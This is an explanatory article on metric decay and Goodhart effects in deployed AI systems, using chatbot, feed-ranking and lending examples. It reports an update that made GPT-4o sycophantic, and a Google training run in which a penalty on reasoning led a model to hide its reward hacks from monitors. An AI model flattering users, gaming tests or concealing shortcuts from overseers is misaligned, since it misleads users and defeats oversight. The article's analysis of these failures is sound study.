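# Metric decay in deployed AI models: why a metric that works today can fail later

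## What a metric measures, and two ways a good score can stop being true

Metric decay is the gradual or sudden loss of the connection between a number used to judge a deployed AI model and the outcome that number stands for. A deployed model is one in real use, such as a filter sorting a company's mail, a forecaster ordering stock for a supermarket, or a chatbot answering customers. Its owners can rarely observe directly how well it does its job, so they track something they can measure, such as clicks, correct alerts, or the error in last week's forecast. After launch, the link between that measure and the outcome can weaken even while the measure still looks good.

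The problem is older than machine learning. Economists and social scientists described versions of it in the 1970s, for the money supply and for police statistics. Its best-known name, Goodhart's law, goes back to a 1975 footnote. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives a reason to expect more of it now, because training a deep network means optimising a measure, so the measure is the target from the start.

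### One chatbot, scored by closed chats

In a hypothetical example, a telecoms company puts a chatbot on its support page to solve customers' problems. Solving those problems is the goal, the outcome people care about. The company's logs don't record whether a problem was solved, but they do record whether a chat ended without a transfer to a human agent, so the company reports the share of chats that ended without a transfer. That share is the metric, the number used as a stand-in for the goal.

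To learn whether the bot really solved a problem, someone has to read the chat, look up the account and perhaps call the customer. The result is ground truth, the best available direct determination of the outcome, though reviewers make mistakes and customers misremember. Review is slow and expensive, so the company checks only an audit sample, which is a set of chats drawn at random from live use and reviewed by hand.

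Validity is how well the metric tracks the goal under present conditions. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluators for AI output, distinguishes content validity (whether a metric represents what it is meant to measure), criterion validity (whether it correlates with a reference standard, in this case human labels) and construct validity (whether it captures an abstraction such as "quality"). Comparing closed chats with an audit sample tests criterion validity, but a comparison made at launch establishes it only for conditions at launch.

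At launch, the metric is 80%, while the audit sample indicates that 76% of problems were actually solved. Most of the difference comes from customers who gave up. Here are two ways the following year might go.

| | Chats closed without a human | Problems the bot really solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| A year later, case A | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| A year later, case B | 82% | 57% | 25 points |

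The bot is equally bad in both cases. Case A is model decay, a fall in the model's real performance after deployment, and the metric shows it. Someone notices the 20-point drop, investigates, and perhaps orders retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data. Case B has the same model decay and also metric decay, meaning the metric has lost validity, so a score in the low eighties no longer means what it did. Perhaps the company put the "speak to a person" button three menus deep, and customers who would once have asked for an agent now close the window. The dashboard shows a slight improvement. Retraining could even do harm if the company gives the new model closed chats as examples of success, because in many of them the customer gave up.

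### Why a stable gap matters more than a high score

Write the metric at time t as true performance plus a gap:

M(t) = T(t) + g(t)

Any change in the metric is then the change in true performance plus the change in the gap. In case A, the metric fell 20 points because true performance fell 19 and the gap changed by 1. A 1-point change in the gap could easily occur by chance in a sample of a few hundred chats. In case B, true performance also fell 19 points, but the gap widened by 21, so the metric rose 2 points.

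So the company can tolerate a large gap as long as it stays constant. Suppose it had also tracked a stricter number, the share of customers who do not contact it again for any reason within 30 days. People come back for unrelated reasons, so this number is 61% at launch, which is 15 points too low. If the gap holds, it is 42% a year later, and the 19-point drop matches the true decline exactly. A manager choosing between dashboards would still much prefer the one showing 82%.

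A stable average gap is not quite enough, though, because errors on individual chats can cancel. Suppose that of 100 chats at launch, 80 closed without a human, and the bot had solved the problem in 74 of them. The other 20 went to an agent, but in 2 of those the bot had already given the right answer and the customer wanted a person to confirm it. That makes 80 closed and 76 solved, a gap of 4. Now suppose that some months later, satisfied customers have started double-checking with an agent while frustrated ones leave, so the bot has solved only 60 of the 80 closed chats (75%) and 16 of the 20 transferred ones (80%). The totals and the gap are unchanged, but the correlation between "closed" and "solved" has fallen from 0.77 to about −0.05, so the closed flag no longer helps anyone pick out good conversations.

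This ordering is also central to work on training rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, tracks a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward, where a value near 1 is healthy and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning sign.

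Correlation can also mislead, because it does not detect a constant bias. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the social psychologist Campbell (1976) borrowed from older laboratory work a distinction between "constant error", or bias, and "variable error", or unreliability. He warned that people who define validity as a correlation tend to leave bias out. A satisfaction score that overstates every customer's view by the same amount correlates with the truth as well as an accurate score does. The company therefore needs to watch both the average gap between the scores and customers' true views and how well the scores rank customers.

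### How the world moves under a model

Let x be an input, such as a customer's question, and y the outcome that goes with it, such as the correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors into a pair of pieces, either of which can change:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Input shift is a change in P(x), meaning that the model sees a different mix of cases while the same input still implies the same outcome. Suppose the bot solves 90% of simple questions and 55% of hard ones. At launch, 60% of questions are simple, so it solves 76% overall. If the simple share falls to 40%, it solves 69% overall, though it handles each kind of question as well as before. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) makes the general point that raw accuracy is an incomplete guide to a model's competence when task difficulty can change.

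Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given an input. Suppose the company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. When a customer asks whether a three-week-old router can be returned, the bot still says yes, which is now wrong. Usage of the term varies, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, including input shift. The distinction matters because under concept drift, something the model learned is no longer true, while under input shift, the model may only be receiving more of the cases it always handled poorly.

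Neither kind of change shows up on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of past cases on which engineers repeatedly score a model. An unchanged model will get the same score on it every year. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however one splits it. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses dated data to fill a grid in which each row is a training cutoff and each column a test period. It then compares a model's score at its own cutoff with its average score over the later periods in that row. The difference directly measures model decay, provided that the score itself stayed valid over those years.

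Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its ground truth. If the company treats a problem as solved only when the customer has gone 30 days without raising it again, the true figure for today's chats arrives next month. Until then, the company has only the metric to go by, and case B can continue unnoticed.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart (1997), *Whither Now?*, recounts a forecast that failed. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a specialist in monetary economics, and the Bank asked him to test whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people and firms would hold. A 1970 paper found quite a stable relationship for both narrow money and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit, reasoning that interest rates alone could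 replace them, and a new regime began in 1971. But broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the estimated relationship predicted.

Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of regime itself. Banks, now encouraged to compete, offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. The equation for narrow money kept working. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the monetary aggregate the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. That pattern became what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone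 puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's 1997 recollection omits "tend to". A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), reports that Andersen later found the same pattern across a range of developed economies, with each country's targeted aggregate relating to the rest of the economy differently from its other aggregates.

Campbell had reached a similar idea while studying how to evaluate social programmes. His law says that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, show both effects. Departments under pressure to raise the rate failed to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. They also distorted criminal justice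 by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that the evidence was "predominantly anecdotal".

The economist Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was after something different: the practice of estimating a model from past data and then using it to simulate a new policy. The model's parameters summarise people's decisions, those decisions rest on what people expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. One of his examples, with the notation simplified, runs like this:

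output = a × (inflation − expected inflation) + trend

As long as inflation averages, say, 2% and everyone expects 2%, the data show a dependable trade-off: each extra point of inflation goes with *a* units of extra output. If a government holds inflation at 5% to raise output, it gets no extra output once people expect 5%, because the two terms in the bracket cancel, even though the statistics were accurate throughout. Lucas thought this problem only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for evaluating policy, so a good forecasting record was no evidence that a model could predict the effect of changing the rules.

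The widely quoted wording of Goodhart's law came later, in Strathern's (1997) *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological essay on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was discussing examinations. The more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less well it distinguishes between students. Strathern took the law from a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, and McIntyre (2000) fairly describes the restatement as more succinct and general than the original.

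The generality comes from leaving out the mechanism, and the mechanisms differ. Goodhart's version requires an authority that steers by a statistic, and Campbell's requires people with a stake in the score. Lucas's requires only that people revise their plans when the rules change, even if the number is neither corrupted nor a target. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, draws much the same distinction between Campbell, who looked at participants exploiting a metric, and Goodhart, who saw a breakdown in inference of the kind Lucas later analysed. Decades later, Goodhart returned to the subject in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, with a setting closer to Campbell's. The training data there are unmanipulated, but the people who later face the model make some sacrifice to alter their inputs.

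The claims also vary in strength. Campbell's is a matter of degree, the 1975 footnote describes a tendency, and Strathern's sentence is all-or-nothing. The graded version fits deployed models better. The closed-chat rate does not become worthless as soon as someone ties a bonus to it, and a gap that ends up at 25 points may well have been 8 points and then 15 earlier.

### Four Goodhart effects, and losses with no optimiser

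A Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between metric and goal that comes from optimising or acting on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, divide such effects into four types. In terms of the chatbot:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses luck, as when the company keeps whichever of twenty bot versions closed the most chats in a trial week.
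- Extremal: a very high score lies outside the range where the link held, since some problems need a human and a closing rate near 100% must include them.
- Causal: an intervention moves the metric by a path that bypasses the goal, as burying the transfer button does.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the metric, such as a contractor who earns a fee per closed chat and ends conversations early.

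*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies that the regressional type is Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because the noise was in the score from the start and selection only exposes it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type the most fundamental of the four, arguing that no inexact metric can avoid it. They also acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed.

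All four types involve somebody selecting on the metric or acting on it, but a metric can also lose validity without either. Manheim mentions a once-useful measure that people keep applying after underlying changes have made it irrelevant. COVID-19 caused such changes within weeks for forecasting and supply-chain models whose scores nobody had been gaming. The changes can also be slower. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) describes "construct drift" in high-stakes English tests: AI tools are changing how people communicate, but test users still interpret the scores using an earlier picture of language use, and standard statistical monitoring of the test can miss the mismatch.

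A change in the mix of inputs can be enough to make a metric less accurate. Suppose the chatbot closes 90% of simple questions and solves all of those it closes, but closes 65% of hard questions and solves only 55%. At launch, when 60% of questions are simple, the metric shows 80% solved and the true rate is 76%. If the mix reverses, so that 60% are hard, the metric shows 75% and the true rate is 69%. The gap grows from 4 points to 6 only because customers ask more hard questions.

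## How optimising a metric weakens it

A developer can weaken a metric just by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the telecoms company from the earlier example builds many versions of its chatbot, scores each one on a week of chats, and deploys the top scorer. Even if no customer or contractor exploits the score, the winner's score will, on average, be higher than its quality warrants. As the versions become more alike, the score also gets worse at telling them apart.

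### Picking the best of a hundred

Write each candidate's score as its true quality plus noise:

M = G + N

G is a candidate's quality, with 0 for the average candidate, and N is luck, such as an easy week of questions. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant use essentially this model for the regressional Goodhart effect.

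The variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Its expected quality is its score multiplied by the fraction of the variance that comes from quality:

expected quality = score × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N))

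Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 1.8. The other half of the score was luck, which won't carry over to next week's chats. A company that launches a bot scoring 3.5 and then measures 1.8 may conclude that the model has decayed, although its quality hasn't changed.

The score overstates true quality by more as the search widens. The best of 10 candidates scores 2.2 and has a true quality of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a true quality of 2.3. In this model, a wider search still finds better candidates, but their true quality rises only half as fast as their score.

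Now suppose the company's engineers drop their weak designs and copy the strong ones, so that true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The test and its noise stay the same. Scores now have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12, and quality accounts for only a fifth of their variance. 0 again marks the average candidate in each field, so that the two cases are comparable.

| Average over many rounds of 100 candidates | Quality varies by 1 | Quality varies by 0.5 |
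|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Winner's true quality | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| True quality of the best candidate available | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Correlation of score with quality | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Pairs of candidates the score puts in the right order | 75% | 65% |

Flipping a coin would put 50% of pairs in the right order. The metric has lost much of its validity because the field improved, and inspecting the test itself would not show this. An engineer who still estimates quality by halving the winning score, as was correct for the old field, will expect 1.4 and get 0.6. If the noise comes from having too few test cases, the company can restore the old correlation by halving the noise, but that takes four times as many cases.

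Selection can weaken a metric just by narrowing the field. If a developer keeps only the top tenth of the original candidates by score, the correlation between score and quality within that shortlist is about 0.38, down from 0.71, because every candidate on it scored high and the remaining differences in score are mostly luck. Scoring the shortlist again on fresh cases would raise the correlation to about 0.6. Validity therefore depends on which candidates the developer compares as well as on the test, and a metric that separated good systems from bad ones may be nearly useless for choosing among the good ones.

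### When the search reaches conditions nobody checked

Regressional effects make a score too optimistic, but in the model above they never make a harder search harmful. A harder search can do harm in the extremal case, where optimisation pushes the system into conditions in which nobody has compared the metric with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is a simplification that was harmless within the range where people checked it. Suppose the company asks reviewers to rate answers of between 50 and 150 words, and finds that longer answers are better. With length L in hundreds of words, let the true relationship be

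quality = 6L − L²

Over that range, the straight line 0.75 + 4L, where L is length in hundreds of words, fits to within a quarter of a point, so the company adopts it as its metric. Training then produces longer and longer answers. True quality peaks at 9 at 300 words, where the line gives 12.75, and falls to 0 at 600 words, where the line gives 24.75. The reviewers' original ratings were right, but they didn't include any 600-word answers.

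The other is a change of regime, where a different process produces the high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an anemometer, a wind gauge, that may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. The software equivalent is a flaw in the scorer. Return to the candidates whose quality and noise each vary by 1, and let one candidate in fifty happen to trigger a bug that adds 10 points to its score and does nothing for its users. With 10 candidates, the winner's true quality averages about 0.9. With 100, it falls to about 0.6, because there is now an 87% chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug, and any such candidate wins. A search ten times as large has produced a worse bot. (With 1,000 candidates the figure recovers to about 1.3, since the company is then choosing the best of roughly twenty bugged candidates, but without the bug it would have been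 2.3.)

A pilot study could easily miss this. If the company checks 10 candidates by hand before relying on the score, there is an 82% chance that none of them triggers the bug, in which case the metric will look sound.

Training causes the same problem as choosing from a list, but more severely. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a reward signal rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times, so even a rare kind of response can become common if the reward overrates it.

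### Thumbs-up and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in this way. In April 2025, it released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks, but it made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

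OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers those ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

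Before the launch, the evidence pointed in different directions:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new model, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their worries were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

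OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

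The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI looked at in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model trained for approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval, whether it has helped its users or flattered them. A rise in thumbs-up had been decent evidence of better answers, but training on the ratings weakened that evidence, which is metric decay. The offline evaluations failed simply because they had never measured sycophancy.

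It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, named several contributing changes, and published no figures separating their effects. The case is better evidence that approval ratings can miss a serious fault than that training on them caused this one. The company's first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that serves them badly over a month.

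OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That last promise will be the hardest to keep, because a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a vague reason to hold back a product that users appear to like, and testers will sometimes be wrong.

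### Ranking feeds by engagement

Social media companies have used a similar signal for longer and on a larger scale. Their ranking models predict which posts each user will click, share, reply to or linger over, and show those posts first. The companies use these actions, called engagement, as a proxy for whether a post was worth the user's time.

Facebook changed its version of the metric in January 2018, announcing that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passively viewing videos and publishers' posts. This was an attempt to move closer to the goal, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that earlier changes to show fewer viral videos had already cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook gave one point for a like, five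 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment, angry or not. The Washington Post reported the same year that Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active, which suggests that those points had added little of value even to Facebook.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking from outside the company by asking users what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the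 tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets that the ranking chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political content the usage numbers conflicted with users' stated preferences.

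The small positive result supports the platforms' main reply, that engagement carries real information about what people want. Users constantly reveal something about their preferences by replying to posts or watching videos to the end, whereas Milli and colleagues acknowledge that platforms rarely observe stated preferences. A company that discarded engagement would therefore know far less about what its users want. The result for political tweets shows where engagement becomes misleading. People also reply to things that annoy them, so a ranking that favours posts likely to get replies will promote some that users would rather not see.

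Stated preferences are also imperfect as a metric. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets per person by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that optimised for stated preferences might therefore please its users while narrowing their view of politics. Milli and colleagues caution that they could not tell from so few tweets per person how such a ranking would behave on a whole platform.

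The audit shows a gap between engagement and what people say they want, but it also captured each feed at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the gap had widened since Twitter began ranking by engagement. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Northwestern University (2026) reports a later, longer experiment in which its researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one and a "diversified" one that ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform, so at least some of what an engagement ranking promotes seems unnecessary for keeping users satisfied.

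### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

The developers meant to optimise the signal in the feed and chatbot cases, but Google did it by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Developers can use how often the reasoning mentions such shortcuts as a convenient metric for how often the model takes them.

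Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. Over the course of the run:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
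- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone counting the words would have reported a large improvement, even though features of the solutions suggested that hacking had increased. If those features reflect the number of hacks fairly well, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't admit rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor relying on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

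In a similar Google run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that developers must leave some alarming sentences uncorrected to keep learning from them.

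## How users adapt to what is measured

Users, like developers, respond to scores. A loan applicant who learns that a lender's model favours heavy phone users can make more calls, and a job seeker can fill a cover letter with the employer's own words. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. People learn or guess the rule that scores them and change their behaviour, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. Their behaviour then differs from the behaviour in the model's training data.

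### Why differences in cost do the damage

Suppose a lender scores applicants on one behaviour x, an index of phone use, and each extra unit of x earns the applicant w units of credit. Changing x by s costs the applicant (c/2)s², so small changes are cheap and large ones increasingly expensive. The applicant chooses s to maximise

ws − (c/2)s²

A little more s brings in w and costs cs, so the applicant stops where the two are equal, at s = w/c.

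If everyone has the same c, everyone's x rises by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This is still concept drift, because a given level of phone use now indicates a worse borrower than it did before, but the lender can correct for it by subtracting that amount from each x. The main loss is the applicants' wasted effort.

The ranking gets worse when c varies between applicants. Suppose w is 1, half the applicants have c = 1, and half have c = 1/4. The first half add 1 to their phone use and the others add 4. An applicant with c = 1/4 whose original x was −1 now shows 3, and beats an applicant with c = 1 who started at 1.5 and now shows 2.5. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the general result that, as the incentive to raise a behaviour grows, the behaviour reveals more about people's ability to game and less about what they would naturally have done.

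They also find that showing the behaviour to more observers can make it less informative to those who already see it. If landlords start using the lender's score too, applicants have more to gain from raising it, and the lender's predictions can get worse even though the lender has changed nothing.

### Refitting to the latest data

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on people who have already adapted. In the lending example, suppose true quality equals each applicant's original x, which has variance 1, and is unrelated to how hard it is for the applicant to game the rule. The lender first fits its rule to applicants who know nothing about the rule. Their phone use predicts quality perfectly, so w = 1.

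Applicants then respond, half of them by w and half by 4w. These shifts lie 1.5w on either side of their average, so they add 2.25w² to the variance of observed phone use. The best-fitting weight on the new data is the covariance of quality with observed phone use, which is still 1, divided by the variance of observed phone use:

new w = 1 / (1 + 2.25w²)

The table shows the lender's results over five rounds. The errors are mean squared errors, excluding the average shift. A lender that ignored phone use and gave everyone the same score would have an error of 1.

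| Round | Weight w | Error on the data used for fitting | Error once applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Eventually | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The low weight in round 2 gave applicants little reason to game, so the data from that round look trustworthy. In round 3, the lender raises the weight to 0.82, expecting an error of 0.18, but applicants start gaming again. The actual error is 1.07, slightly worse than ignoring phone use altogether. The swings shrink slowly, and the weight settles near 0.57.

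With costs of 1 and 1/10, the 2.25 in the formula becomes 20.25, and w ends up alternating between about 0.95 and 0.05 instead of converging. Each time the lender returns to 0.95, the error on the latest data is about 0.05, but the real error is about 16. The dividing line is a low cost of 1/5, above which refitting eventually converges. Retraining therefore doesn't always fix the problem, and a good score on fresh data is poor evidence that a new rule will work when the rule will change the incentives that produced those data.

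Even where refitting settles, the lender can do better by choosing the weight that minimises the error after applicants respond. That weight is 0.49, and it gives an error of 0.39, compared with 0.43 where refitting settles. But the lender has to keep that weight, even though refitting to data from people responding to 0.49 would always raise it to 0.65. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, draw the same contrast between a fixed point, where refitting no longer changes the rule, and a flatter rule to which the designer commits. They note that commitment is more realistic for a single designer, such as a search engine or a government agency, than for a competitive credit market, where lenders settle on whatever fits best after the fact.

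*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a similar case with three behaviours. The standard rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Refitting it repeatedly produces rules that still alternate after a thousand rounds. A rule that accounts for how hard the behaviours are to game has an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 in use. Anyone choosing between the two by error on the training data would pick the standard rule, whose error in use is about 600 times larger.

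The result depends on how the developer retrains. In a related simulation with different costs, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, refit the rule to data from all earlier rounds, not just the latest. The error fell from about 4,000 to 626, then to 8, then to 4, and eventually came close to the error of the rule that allowed for gaming. Keeping old data reduces the swings, although the first two rules would still have done a lot of damage.

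### Paying people in Kenya to game a model

The same researchers tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya commonly use phone data to decide who gets a small digital loan, and about 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Regulations prevented the team from lending, so it built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what a model inferred about them.

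The experiment had three parts:

- In control weeks, participants used their phones normally. The researchers used these data to fit standard models predicting characteristics such as income and intelligence.
- In other weeks, the app offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
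- In the last part, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it guessed was, for example, a high earner. Some participants knew only the target, while others also saw the formula and an interactive earnings calculator.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, which is the variation in c that makes a ranking less accurate. By the 2025 estimates, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

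Participants who didn't know the formula were bad at gaming it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with about 75% when participants could see it. Secrecy protected the models here, at least over a few weeks. Borrowers dealing with a real lender have longer to learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

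The 2020 paper reports that disclosing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard models by about 23%, and that a model allowing for gaming costs cut the loss to about 8%. Later versions give different figures. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, report losses of 17% and 6%, while the 2025 version reports 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points. The model that allows for gaming does better in each version, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

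The 2025 percentages refer to the typical error in dollars. When the formula was secret, the standard models' payments missed their targets by $3.78. Disclosure raised that error to $4.64, while the disclosed robust models missed by $4.13. The 9.3% is the difference in error between the disclosed robust models and the secret standard ones. Disclosure raised the robust models' own error by about 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13.

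There are two reasons not to apply the 23% to a real lender. First, the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even before anyone gamed them, those models were barely better than paying everyone the same amount. The average also covers targets that phone data predict much better, such as how active someone is on the phone. Second, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose targets partly because the standard and robust formulas differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this tends to favour targets that are more sensitive to gaming. That is reasonable in a stress test, but it probably makes the average loss larger than it would be for a random set of targets.

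### Cover letters after an AI writing tool

People can also adapt because a new tool makes an old behaviour easy. On Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short-term remote work, applicants bid for jobs and attach a brief cover letter. A letter tailored to the job used to suggest that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared about the work. On 19 April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote such a letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

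In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied how an AI tool for writing cover letters affected more than 5 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post, then compared changes among workers who had access to the tool with changes among those who didn't. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

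The timing complicates the estimates because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier, on 14 March, and workers could use it to write letters too. Cui and colleagues therefore assume that any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups had stabilised within a month. The estimated rise in tailoring holds under moderate violations of the assumption that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, but the 5% rise in callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) does not.

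The headline 52% fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks comes from a weaker design than the estimate for the letters themselves. It is a before-and-after change in a regression coefficient for the whole market, with no unaffected group of employers for comparison, so GPT-4 and general publicity about AI may account for some of it. However, a month-by-month analysis that allows for a separate change after GPT-4 finds a drop in the first month after the tool arrived. The link weakened by 36% among letters from applicants who had not used the site's tool, compared with 70% among letters from those who had. Some applicants in the first group may have used ChatGPT, but the pattern also fits employers becoming sceptical of all polished letters.

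Employers turned to reputation instead. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, grew by 22%. That score is harder to fake, but newcomers have no past work to show.

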